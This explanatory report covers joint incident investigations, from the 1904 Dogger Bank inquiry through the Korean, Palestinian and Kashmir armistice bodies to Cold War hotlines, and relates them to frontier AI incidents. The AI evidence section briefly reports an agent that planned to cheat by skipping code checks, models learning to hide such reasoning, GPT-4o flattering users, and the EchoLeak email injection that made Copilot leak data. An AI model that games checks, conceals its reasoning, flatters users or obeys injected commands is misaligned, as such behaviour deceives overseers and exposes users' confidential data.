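# Joint incident investigation for frontier AI and what happens when a party withdraws

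## How joint investigations work and how parties leave them

In a joint investigation, two or more parties to an incident, which may be states, companies or other bodies, share evidence and help establish what happened. An incident is an event in which a system or an actor caused harm, broke a rule or crossed a boundary it should not have crossed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Rival governments have jointly investigated naval shootings, armistice violations and air crashes, though many of these arrangements broke down when one party stopped cooperating. In 2026, the need for joint investigations also arose for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them.

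The Dogger Bank incident of 1904 is an early case with most of the elements of a joint investigation. On the night of 21 October, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan opened fire on trawlers from the English port of Hull near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. The Russian lookouts thought they had seen Japanese torpedo boats. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary, *The Dogger Bank Case*. Britain had the fishermen's testimony, while Russia had the admiral, his orders and his lookouts. Neither government could tell from its own evidence whether a torpedo boat had been there, and neither had much reason to believe the other.

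France suggested an international commission of inquiry, a procedure that the 1899 Hague peace conference had created. Disagreement over blame nearly ended the plan before anyone signed it. The Evening Post (1904), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the Russian ambassador in London warned his government that Britain would act alone if Russia backed out. The compromise let the commission judge people of any nationality, so the text did not presume Russian guilt.

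Five admirals then met in Paris and reported on 26 February 1905. Choate's dispatch of 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, encloses their full report. All five agreed that the fishermen had done nothing hostile. A majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that the firing was not justifiable; the report records the Russian commissioner's dissent. The admirals could not determine why the port-side guns had kept firing, for lack of evidence. Russia accepted the result and paid about $300,000.

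### What each kind of inquiry can establish

Both governments had already investigated the shooting separately. The papers at Royal Museums Greenwich include a 1904 report by commissioners of the Board of Trade, a British ministry. This was a one-sided investigation, meaning one conducted by or for one party without the other's cooperation. Such an inquiry can quickly and thoroughly examine whatever its own side holds, but it cannot test the other side's account, and the other side can dismiss its findings.

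A joint investigation can establish facts that both parties have trouble denying afterwards, because their own people questioned the witnesses and signed the report. It cannot make anyone act on those facts, and the Hague rules left each government free to decide what to do about a commission's findings. Article 9 of the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* also limits its recommendation of commissions of inquiry to disputes over facts "involving neither honour nor vital interests". The Dogger Bank shooting arguably involved both, and so would most AI incidents serious enough that two rival states would both want to know what happened.

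A hotline is a standing, tested communication line that named contacts use to warn each other or ask questions. A message can arrive within minutes, but the receiver has to take it on trust, so the parties cannot jointly establish facts over a hotline. In 1905, a majority of the admirals came close to describing the need for one when they regretted that the Russian commander had sailed through the Strait of Dover without telling the authorities there that the trawlers needed help.

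### The five parts of an arrangement

The designers of a joint investigation have to settle what triggers it, who hands over evidence, how the investigators reach decisions, who controls publication, and how a party may leave. The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904) is only a few pages long and leaves several of these points loosely defined.

The two governments had not agreed in advance on what would open an inquiry, so after the shooting they had to negotiate a mandate giving investigators authority for a set period, and its scope, meaning the events, dates and questions the inquiry could cover. This took five weeks in the middle of a crisis, and either side could have refused without legal consequences. A standing arrangement avoids the delay by naming in advance the events or complaints that open an inquiry.

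The parties promised to supply the commission with evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", so each government could decide how much to provide. The wording closely follows the Hague convention of 1899 and is probably why governments were willing to sign such texts at all.

The rule for decisions was much firmer. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied one admiral, and those four chose a fifth. If they couldn't agree, the Emperor of Austria would name him. Three of the five votes decided any point. Under a consensus rule, the other common choice, the Russian member could have blocked the finding on torpedo boats. The report would then have contained only its unanimous findings: that the fishermen were innocent, that the Russian fleet's admiral did all he could to spare the boats he recognised as trawlers, and that he had good enough reason to sail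 on. Two of those three findings favour the fleet's admiral. Some later bodies have used a neutral chair to break ties, so it matters most who picks the chair.

All five commissioners had to sign their report and give it to the two governments. The declaration contains no rule on publication, and the British government printed the report for Parliament. Other arrangements give a party a redaction right, which lets it remove material from a report before publication.

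The declaration also contained no exit terms. *Exiting Treaties* (Laurence Helfer, 2005) sorts treaties into six types by their exit terms. Some let a state leave at any time. Others bar exit for a fixed number of years, allow it only at set intervals, or allow it only on a single occasion. Under some, a state leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement, and some treaties are silent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties creates a presumption that states may not leave silent treaties unilaterally, though states under enough pressure have left anyway.

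Helfer describes a trade-off for drafters. If exit is easy, more states will join and promise more, but they will also be tempted to leave as soon as a promise becomes inconvenient, and the others will be less willing to invest in the arrangement. In an investigation, the promise predictably becomes inconvenient when the findings start to implicate someone. The Geneva Conventions on the laws of war address a similar problem. A state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace has come and the release of protected prisoners is complete.

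### Ways of leaving

Withdrawal means a party's exit from an arrangement, either by formal notice or by ceasing to attend, answer or supply evidence. Helfer notes that formal notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Most arms control treaties require the withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events, but that state decides whether such events have occurred.

A party can also leave without sending a letter. It can boycott, remaining a member but no longer turning up, as North Korea did with the Korean armistice commission in the 1990s. It can refuse to provide evidence, keeping its seat and vote while the investigators run out of material; the 1904 wording would have allowed this. If the mandate runs for a fixed term and renewal needs consent, the party can end the inquiry with a single veto. It can also stop paying. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International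 Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) gives the example of the United States, which has delayed or withheld its dues to the United Nations and has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Blocking appointments closely resembles vetoing a renewal. The appeals body kept its legal authority but ran short of judges to exercise it.

Whether a party withdraws formally or boycotts matters because a formal notice sets a departure date. Most international organizations impose a waiting period of six months to a year, during which the remaining members can bargain. A boycott has no such period, and the members may argue for months about whether the party has left at all.

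### What research on exit has found

Nearly all the systematic research on withdrawal concerns exits by formal notice. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5 percent) had ever lost a member through formal notice. Even so, exits were more common than lawyers had assumed, with a state leaving a treaty about once every ten days from 1975 on. As a share of the growing total of ratifications, exits stayed level or fell slightly.

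The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas study withdrawals from organizations rather than treaties. Their first data set, from 2019, covered about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. Their 2026 brief uses a data set covering a longer period, with 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and no upward trend. States do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and roughly half of those that do leave later return.

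The best predictor of withdrawal is how far a state's preferences have drifted from those of the other members. States with declining power are also more likely to leave, presumably because their bargaining position will only get worse. Nationalism, which many commentators blame, showed no link with withdrawals in the data for 1975 to 2014. The sources differ on whether one withdrawal leads to others. The 2019 analysis listed this contagion among the main drivers, while the 2026 brief treats most exits as one-offs. Both can be right if states follow mainly when a powerful member leaves first. For example, after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states had followed by 2017.

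Research is split on whether international organizations with more authority drive their members out, which matters for a joint investigator with real powers. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite one study, by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, in which organizations with more authority lost more members, and another, by Dijkstra and Ghassim, that found no relationship. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves studied 532 organizations and found that the average withdrawal did not raise the risk of an organization's death, but the exit of a founding member did.

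The reassuring result about survival mostly does not carry over to investigation bodies, because the data include only organizations with at least three member states, and many joint investigations have two parties. Helfer excluded two-party treaties from his count because one exit ends them. A body for frontier AI would have few founders, each holding evidence that nobody else has, so the finding about founding members is more relevant.

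The high rate of return also offers limited reassurance about investigations, because parties can take years to come back. The United States left the UN's cultural organization, UNESCO, in the 1980s and returned in 2003. Iceland stayed out of the International Whaling Commission for ten years. An organization can wait that long, but witnesses forget and companies delete logs. An investigation needs durability, meaning the ability to keep producing credible findings when a party is hostile or has left. Membership counts don't measure this, and they miss boycotts and refusals to provide evidence, which may well be how parties usually leave an inquiry.

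The bargaining account seems to apply to investigations too. Britain made its threat in November 1904 to get better terms, and it got them. If most threats are like this, a waiting period is worth including in an investigation agreement, as long as the duty to preserve evidence continues during it. The law offers some help because, as Helfer points out, a state that leaves a treaty is freed from future obligations but remains answerable for those that arose before its exit took effect.

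### What evidence an AI incident leaves, and who holds it

Many recent AI incidents involve agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator would need to explain an incident involving an agent. The investigator would mainly need the activity log, a record of everything that went into and came out of the system: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages the agent read, the commands it issued, and the time of each. The investigator would also need records of the tools, such as which accounts the agent could use and what errors it encountered.

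The log may also contain the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. This can be very revealing. In one OpenAI test, an agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But written reasoning does not always match what produced the behaviour, and developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can end up with one that hides the reasoning and still cheats. An investigator therefore has to check the reasoning against the actions in the log.

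Logs show what an agent did, but to find out why, investigators may have to run the same situation again with the exact version of the model. This requires its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the surrounding software. The training data (the text and human feedback from which the model learned) can explain a tendency that no single log would reveal. Even full access may not reveal the cause. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users after an update in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked good separately may have combined badly.

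The developer holds nearly all of this information. The model usually runs on servers that the company owns or rents, so requests and answers pass through its systems. The company has reasons not to share what it holds. Logs contain users' private information, training methods are trade secrets, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Outsiders are left with public information, as with EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could list the probable causes from public notices, but they could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for a user's request or had recognised them and obeyed anyway.

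Companies also keep the evidence for only a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the company stores nothing by default. Britain and Russia took five weeks to agree on a mandate, and in that time an AI incident log kept for the default 30 days could be deleted.

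Other parties hold some of the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build products on a model, and cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A company that an agent breaks into has its own server records. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, but whoever was operating it has the logs. This evidence can show that something happened, and sometimes to whom, but it rarely explains why a model acted as it did.

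Most AI incidents therefore lack the balance of 1904, when each side held evidence that the other needed. If a developer declines to answer questions, it loses little access to the facts, while an investigator independent of the company may lose almost all access. Independent investigators began work on frontier AI only in 2026, around the time of the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they depended on what the companies chose to show them.

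## Armistice commissions in Palestine, Kashmir and Korea, from 1949

The Dogger Bank admirals investigated one night's shooting and then disbanded. A ceasefire needs a more permanent body, because troops on either side of a new line will keep clashing and each army will blame the other. The ceasefires in Palestine and Kashmir in 1949 and in Korea in 1953 therefore came with standing bodies that could investigate complaints as they arrived. In all three places, one party eventually stopped taking part.

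### Palestine: a chair with the deciding vote

Israel and Egypt signed an armistice at Rhodes on 24 February 1949, according to the United Nations' *Egyptian-Israeli General Armistice Agreement* (1949). Lebanon, Jordan and Syria signed their own agreements with Israel within months. Each agreement created a Mixed Armistice Commission. Under the Lebanese agreement, as reproduced on the history website HistoryCentral, Israel and Lebanon each appointed two members. The fifth member, the chair, was the head of the UN's truce observers or one of their senior officers.

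When a party complained, UN observers investigated on site, and the commission could then vote on whether a party had broken the armistice. The two delegations tended to vote against each other, so the chair often decided the outcome. The observers' findings could also have direct legal effect. Under the Syrian agreement, which Palquest reproduces, an armed advance into the demilitarized zone counted as a flagrant violation once UN representatives had confirmed it.

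This system could produce findings that one side opposed, but it could not enforce them. After the armistice with Jordan put the village of Wadi Fukin on the Israeli side of the line, the Israeli army expelled the inhabitants. The commission decided by majority that the expulsion was a violation and that the villagers should go home. UN observers escorted them back, but the villagers found most of their houses destroyed, and the army forced them out again.

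A party that cannot block a finding can still refuse to attend. Israel stopped attending regular meetings of its commission with Syria in 1951, in a dispute over the demilitarized zone. In March 1954, gunmen killed eleven people on an Israeli bus at Scorpion Pass in the Negev desert, and Israel asked its commission with Jordan to hold Jordan responsible. The chair abstained because the evidence did not show who the attackers were. The motion failed, and Israel boycotted that commission too. In 1956, after invading Egypt, Israel declared that its armistice with Egypt was over and rejected the commission set up under it. The UN did not accept that one party could end the agreement, but it could not make Israel attend.

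A chair who casts the deciding vote is answerable for every result, including a decision to blame nobody, so a disappointed party can treat the chair as an opponent.

### Kashmir: complaints from one side only

According to the United Nations Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan, the first unarmed UN observers arrived in Kashmir in January 1949. They were to accompany the local authorities in their investigations, report as completely and impartially as possible, and avoid interfering with either army. That July, India and Pakistan agreed at Karachi on a ceasefire line, which local commanders from both sides would verify on the ground with the observers' help. If the commanders disagreed, a UN military adviser would make the final decision. From 1951 the observers investigated complaints of violations and sent their findings to both parties and the UN Secretary-General. No commission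 of the parties oversaw the observers or voted on their findings.

India and Pakistan went to war again in 1971. In the Simla Agreement of July 1972, they agreed on a new Line of Control, which mostly followed the old line. India then argued that the observers' mandate had lapsed because it concerned the 1949 line, and Pakistan disagreed. But India's army has lodged no complaints with the observers since January 1972, six months before the new line existed, so India may have decided to stop before it made the legal argument.

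India let the observers stay and still gives them security and transport. But it bars them from patrols and field investigations on its side of the line, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Successive Secretaries-General have held that only the Security Council can end the mission, and the Council has not done so. The Hindu's *Time U.N. observers left Kashmir* (2013) reports that when India suggested ending the mission in January 2013, Pakistan's ambassador replied that the mandate was fully valid.

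Pakistan has continued to submit complaints, and a complaint from one side is enough to start an inquiry. A UN spokesman confirmed in 2015 that the observers follow up requests from either party, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported. The observers had just visited the Sialkot area, where, according to a Pakistani newspaper, they were told that Pakistan's army had responded to unprovoked Indian fire. They could not cross the line to ask the Indian troops. Pakistan itself may not cooperate fully, since The Wire writes that it is believed to keep the observers away from the line as well. The *Mandate* page on UNMOGIP's website nevertheless lists field visits and observation posts along the Line of Control among the mission's work.

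The findings go to the Secretary-General, and the two parties receive a summary. The Secretary-General last reported to the Security Council on the mission in 1972. The arrangement has continued for more than half a century since India withdrew, but the public learns almost nothing from it about who fired on whom.

### Korea: equal delegations and no chair

The Korean War ended on 27 July 1953 with an armistice that the parties have never replaced with a peace treaty. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, signed for one side. The North Korean army and the Chinese People's Volunteers, the force China had sent, signed for the other. South Korea did not sign. The agreement drew a demarcation line across the peninsula, with a demilitarized zone extending two kilometres on either side.

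*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the two bodies meant to keep the Korean armistice working. The first, the Military Armistice Commission, had ten senior officers and no neutral chair. United Nations Command appointed five of the officers, and North Korea and China jointly appointed the other five.

If one side called a meeting to complain of a violation, the other had to attend. The commission, or the senior member of either side, could send a joint observer team to investigate inside the demilitarized zone. Under the armistice (text at the USC US-China Institute), these teams were to have complete freedom of movement there. According to *The Frontlines of Freedom* (Hahn 2022), each team had two or three middle-ranking officers from each side. The team reported to the commission, which was supposed to determine whether a violation had occurred, inform both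 commanders and settle the matter by negotiation. The commission had five officers from each side and nobody to break a tie, so a finding against either army needed that army's consent.

The second body, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, monitored both sides' agreement not to bring in additional troops or better weapons. It was to watch five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and to investigate suspected violations outside the demilitarized zone if the Military Armistice Commission asked. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, whatever its sympathies. This commission could therefore split evenly, like the first, and it soon did.

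In October 1953, the United Nations Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Czechoslovak and Polish members at first refused to send a team. When inspectors reached the airfield, they found no crates. The Swiss member then asked for the aviation journal to find out whether the fighters had been there during the war, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that they had. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign this, so the commission sent no report.

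Routine inspections were little better. In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice. They checked about four trains a week at one border station, and the loads always matched the North Korean figures exactly. The South imposed similar restrictions from April 1954.

The United Nations Command was the first party to abandon part of the Korean arrangement. It complained that the North had filed only 162 reports on arriving weapons, none mentioning aircraft, while the command had filed 1,969. In June 1956 it ended inspections in the South, and the neutral commission withdrew its teams from both halves of the country. A year later the command also suspended the ban on new weapons, which had hindered its plans to modernise its forces. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, and Jonsson concludes that suspending the inspections broke it. North Korea still cited the episode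 in the 1990s to justify its own departure.

### The joint observer teams, 1953 to 1967

The two sides cut back the joint teams almost immediately. According to Hahn, they dropped the weekly reports in December 1953, went from ten teams to six in March 1954, and settled on five in July 1955. Both sides wanted fewer teams, though they bargained over how many to keep.

North Korea convened a joint team 37 times between 1957 and 1963, and United Nations Command did so 17 times between 1953 and 1963. The teams investigated matters including infiltration by armed spies, border crossings, shootings and the return of people who had strayed over the line. Few of these investigations settled anything important, and some teams submitted no report. Between 1966 and 1968, when fighting in the zone was unusually severe, North Korea refused all but one of 40 proposals for a joint investigation. United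 Nations Command (1968) protested that these investigations would not have required the teams to enter territory under North Korean control. A wish to keep foreign officers out of the North therefore cannot fully explain the refusals.

The exception was a gunfight near Guard Post Ouellette, a United Nations Command position very close to the demarcation line. On 5 April 1967, three North Korean soldiers crossed the line in front of the guard post. Shooting broke out, and soldiers at a North Korean post joined in. After about 50 minutes, five North Koreans were dead and one was wounded.

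A joint team met at the nearest boundary marker the next morning, with an American colonel leading one half and a North Korean lieutenant colonel the other. They inspected the site together. The day after, each officer read out a prepared statement, and the team's report consisted of the two statements. When the full commission met on 8 April, both delegations said the investigation had proved them right. They also argued about which side had called the meeting first, because calling it put the other side's violation on record.

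This is the last joint investigation that Hahn records. The officers arrived within a day, both sides had access, and two of the bodies were still there. Investigators elsewhere often lack these advantages, but the team still could not say who had fired first. Hahn infers from newspapers and the commission's minutes that the United Nations Command post fired at the soldiers as they crossed. The team had no neutral member who could weigh one account against the other, and its rules let it submit both. At the Dogger Bank inquiry, by contrast, a majority could decide against the Russian member.

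The Military Armistice Commission itself went on meeting for another 24 years. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson 2009) puts the total at 459 plenary meetings, of which North Korea and China called 340. The commission was useful for talking and issuing propaganda, and lower-level officers could use the same channels to arrange practical matters, but it had stopped working as an investigative body long before North Korea left it.

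### How the Korean bodies broke down, 1991 to 1995

On 25 March 1991, United Nations Command appointed a South Korean, Major General Hwang Won Tak, as its senior member on the commission. North Korea refused to accept his credentials, arguing that a South Korean could not speak for the command because South Korea had not signed the armistice and did not belong to the command. The command replied that the armistice did not specify the senior member's nationality or require the other side's approval.

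Jonsson sides with the command on the law, but the appointment was a blunder if the aim was to keep the commission working. A South Korean officer had informally asked the North beforehand and been told no, and the neutral commission had warned both sides in writing that January. James Lee, a long-serving adviser to United Nations Command, later wrote that his side had assumed North Korea would not give up the meetings because it needed them as a platform for propaganda. Lee also thought the North had a larger reason to object, because it wanted a peace treaty with the United States alone and the departure of American troops, and accepting Hwang would have meant treating South Korea as a party.

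North Korea withdrew in stages. The commission held its last full meeting on 13 February 1991, and in May 1991 North Korea stopped supplying reports on troop movements and weapons. When South Korean soldiers killed three armed North Koreans about a kilometre south of the line in May 1992, United Nations Command investigated alone and found that they had infiltrated deliberately. It asked North Korea seven times to attend a meeting about the incident, then held the meeting without it. North Korea said South Korea had invented the incident, and that August it recalled its senior member from the commission.

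North Korea gave formal notice of withdrawal on 28 April 1994, more than three years after its boycott began, but still promised to respect the armistice, avoid hostile acts and keep the military telephone open. In May it set up a Panmunjom Mission, named after the border village where the two sides met. Its members were the same officers who had sat on the commission, but now they wanted to deal with the American military directly. They removed their microphones, a telephone and document boxes from the conference room. China announced at North Korea's request that it would recall its delegation, and did so in December.

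The armistice had no provision for one side to leave, and any change to it needed the agreement of both commanders. The United Nations Command therefore declared that the commission still existed and continued to staff its own half. This preserved the commission's legal authority, but North Korea ignored that authority whenever the command invoked it.

The neutral commission lost members as well. After communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia and Poland, North Korea no longer regarded either country as a friend. When Czechoslovakia split in January 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor. It cut off the delegation's food, water and electricity, and the Czechs left in April. It then pressed the Polish delegation to go, threatening to end all support and saying it could not guarantee the delegates' safety. The Poles left in early March 1995. Poland kept its seat,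 and its delegates began travelling through South Korea to the commission's headquarters to sign documents.

### Special investigations, generals' talks and the telephone

United Nations Command now investigates incidents by itself. Its special investigation teams are drawn from the command's own countries and contain no North Koreans. As its authority for these teams, it cites paragraph 27 of the armistice, which authorised either side's senior member to send out joint observer teams. In August 2015, officers from South Korea, the United States, New Zealand and Colombia spent two days examining a land mine explosion that had injured two South Korean soldiers, and concluded that North Korea had planted the mines (U.S. Forces Korea, 2015). Another team examined both the North Korean shelling of Yeonpyeong island and the South Korean return fire (United Nations Command, *Special investigation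 into the Korean People's Army attack on Yeonpyeong-Do*, 2010).

The remaining neutral members often watch these investigations and write their own assessment. They also observe joint American and South Korean military exercises. The Korea Times (2015) reported that North Korean state media had called their commission a "servant of the U.S." General Gerber of the commission told the newspaper that the commission had lost its role between the two sides but still had to be impartial in the South. Such observers can catch an investigator ignoring evidence or treating an ally leniently, but they cannot supply what the absent party withholds.

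In December 1994, North Korea shot down an American helicopter that had strayed across the line. One pilot was killed and the other captured. Contact between the armies resumed within days, when American and North Korean generals met outside the commission, and the North released the surviving pilot before the end of the month. Regular talks between generals took another three and a half years to arrange. Four officers from each side attended the first round at Panmunjom on 23 June 1998. South Korea, Britain and Thailand sat with the United States, and all of them could speak, whereas only the senior members had spoken in the commission.

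The talks had no investigative procedure. Just before the first round, South Korea had caught a North Korean submarine off its coast with its crew dead inside. United Nations Command presented evidence of a spying mission, and North Korea said the engine had failed during an exercise. The practical result was the return of the crew's bodies. A year later, the two sides were discussing tension in the Yellow Sea when they heard that their navies were fighting there. They took a 15-minute break to confirm it, then argued over who had fired first. North Korean officers had already said the talks were a forum for discussion and not a way to implement the armistice.

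The telephone line at Panmunjom has outlasted the joint investigations, though with interruptions. It connects the duty officers of United Nations Command and the North Korean army, while the Moscow–Washington hotline connects governments. North Korea kept the line open when it boycotted the commission in 1991 and when it left the commission in 1994. In 2013 it declared the armistice void and cut the line. For about five years, officers from the command read their messages through megaphones at the demarcation line, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command*. Voice of America (2011) had already reported that the North Koreans did not collect mail left for them.

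The hotline between the United Nations Command and the Korean People's Army reopened in July 2018. When North Korea later cut its communications with South Korea, it kept this line open (Nautilus Institute, *Hotline Between Two Koreas*, 2021). In December 2024 officers still made contact at set times twice a day, according to a military photo caption (Trembath, *The United Nations Command-Korean People's Army Hotline*, 2024). The daily calls show whether the line works before anyone urgently needs it. North Korea has probably kept answering because a call commits it to nothing.

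### The sinking of the Cheonan

On the night of 26 March 2010 an explosion broke the South Korean warship Cheonan in two near the sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea led the first inquiry. United Nations Command's *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010) gives the inquiry's membership as 47 South Korean civilian and military experts and 24 experts from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Sweden.

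The investigators raised the two halves of the hull and listed 15 possible causes, including a fuel tank explosion and a collision. They ruled out 13, leaving a moored mine and a torpedo exploding under the keel. In May, trawlers dragging a special net near the site brought up propellers, a motor and a steering section. These parts matched drawings in material that North Korea had given to foreign buyers of its torpedoes, and a Korean marking on them was consistent with one on a North Korean torpedo that the South already had. On 20 May the inquiry concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship and that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to a North Korean submarine having fired it.

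The evidence for the submarine was weaker in that much of it was secret. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (2014) attributed the submarine finding to a separate intelligence task force made up of South Korea, the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain. The prosecutor did not list Sweden, the only foreign country in the main inquiry that had not been South Korea's wartime ally.

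United Nations Command then sent its own special investigation team, with officers from the United States, Britain, France, Turkey and four other countries. From 21 to 27 May, the team inspected the wreck and the torpedo parts, but it relied heavily on the first inquiry's reports and briefings, so its agreement is only partly independent confirmation. It found North Korea responsible beyond reasonable doubt, a stricter standard than the one it had set out to apply. It also cleared a second South Korean warship, which had fired 133 rounds that night at a radar contact that turned out to be birds.

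Swedish, Swiss and Polish officers from the neutral commission observed the team's work. They praised it as professional and objective, but complained that the team had kept them out of the intelligence briefing and given them edited or selected versions instead. They asked for the same access as the countries contributing troops. They also reached a more cautious conclusion, that on the information available to them someone had violated the armistice in connection with the sinking, without naming North Korea. They supported the team's recommendations.

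North Korea denied everything and, on the day the first inquiry announced its findings, proposed to send an "inspection group" to the South to examine the evidence. South Korea replied that the armistice bodies would handle the matter. North Korea answered that the commission was "nothing more than a name" and that the dispute was between the two Koreas. The command's team recommended asking North Korea to accept a joint observer team and China to return to the commission. Each side was offering a form of joint examination that the other had already rejected. Some of this was surely posturing, but a procedure that both still recognised would at least have made a refusal harder to explain.

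On 9 July the Security Council issued a statement that condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. It noted both the South Korean-led inquiry's conclusion and North Korea's denial. The United States sent the command's report to the Council two weeks later. The physical evidence had persuaded the governments that took part in the inquiry, but the Council could not issue a common finding without the agreement of China, North Korea's ally.

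### Shots at a guard post in 2020

The second case was much smaller. At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, a North Korean guard post fired four heavy machine-gun rounds at a post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone. South Korean soldiers answered 32 minutes later with two volleys and two broadcast warnings. A multinational team from United Nations Command investigated, with the neutral commission observing and the South Korean army cooperating fully. The command invited the North Korean army to provide information, and the North Korean army acknowledged the request but never formally replied.

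United Nations Command (2020) found that both Koreas had violated the armistice, but could not determine whether the four North Korean shots were deliberate or a mistake. The rounds showed that someone in the northern post had fired. The soldiers who might have explained why were in North Korea, as were any orders or weapons records. Intent was the most important question because an accident calls for better weapons handling, while a deliberate attack may call for a military response.

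The finding against South Korea makes the rest of the report more believable, and it was not the only such finding. After North Korean drones crossed the border in December 2022, United Nations Command found that the North had broken the armistice and that South Korea's attempts to bring the drones down had complied with the rules. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the same inquiry also found South Korea had violated the armistice in its military operations. The command can reach such findings about South Korea because the South Korean army lets its investigators in, but for North Korean conduct it has only the evidence that crosses the demarcation line.

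## Hotlines, naval talks and arms-treaty commissions, from 1963

From 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their governments, yearly talks between their navies, and private commissions attached to arms treaties. Like the Panmunjom telephone, these arrangements required little of either side, and none could jointly investigate an incident as the Dogger Bank admirals had. Most kept working through some of the worst years of the Cold War, whereas calls on the hotlines that the United States later set up with China repeatedly went unanswered.

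### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) establishing a direct link for use in emergencies. Each government had to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

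Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) reports that the hotline connected teletype machines, which send and print typed text, over a 10,000-mile cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The backup radio circuit ran through Tangier, according to a copy of the agreement's terms at the Aerospace Corporation. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. The American broadcaster VOA explains that the designers preferred writing because leaders speaking in real time might misunderstand each other or lose their tempers.

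The line opened on 30 August 1963, and its operators tested it every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets replied with Chekhov. Each American shift included an officer who knew Russian and followed world affairs, so the shift could translate a real message at once.

The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. *Hot Line Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists, credits the line with preventing misunderstandings about American fleet movements in that war. The Soviet government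 had to take Johnson's explanation on trust at first, but the warning was much more useful because Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could soon check it by watching where the aircraft went.

The two governments used the line again in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. They added satellite circuits in 1978 and, in 1986, fax machines that could send maps and charts. During the Carter administration, the Soviets asked Washington not to send routine messages over the line.

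An agreement of September 1987 created a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital as a separate channel for routine messages. The centers opened in 1988. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, such as announcements of missile tests or of the movement of weapons covered by a treaty. The centers could exchange these notices regularly without causing alarm, whereas a message on the leaders' line would suggest that something had gone badly wrong.

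### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) describes two collisions on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan in 1967. They caused only dents and bent guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains might in future use their weapons. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

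The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the talks' practical character and to the naval officers who conducted them. The main dispute was over whether to set fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recounts that the Soviets wanted them, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the navies could return to the question, and Russian officials were still raising it in 2017.

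The navy secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, ships must stay clear of the other side's formations, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from what they are watching. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects at the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Commanders must also signal what they are about to do. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (European Leadership Network, 2016) lists signals for launching aircraft and for submarines exercising nearby.

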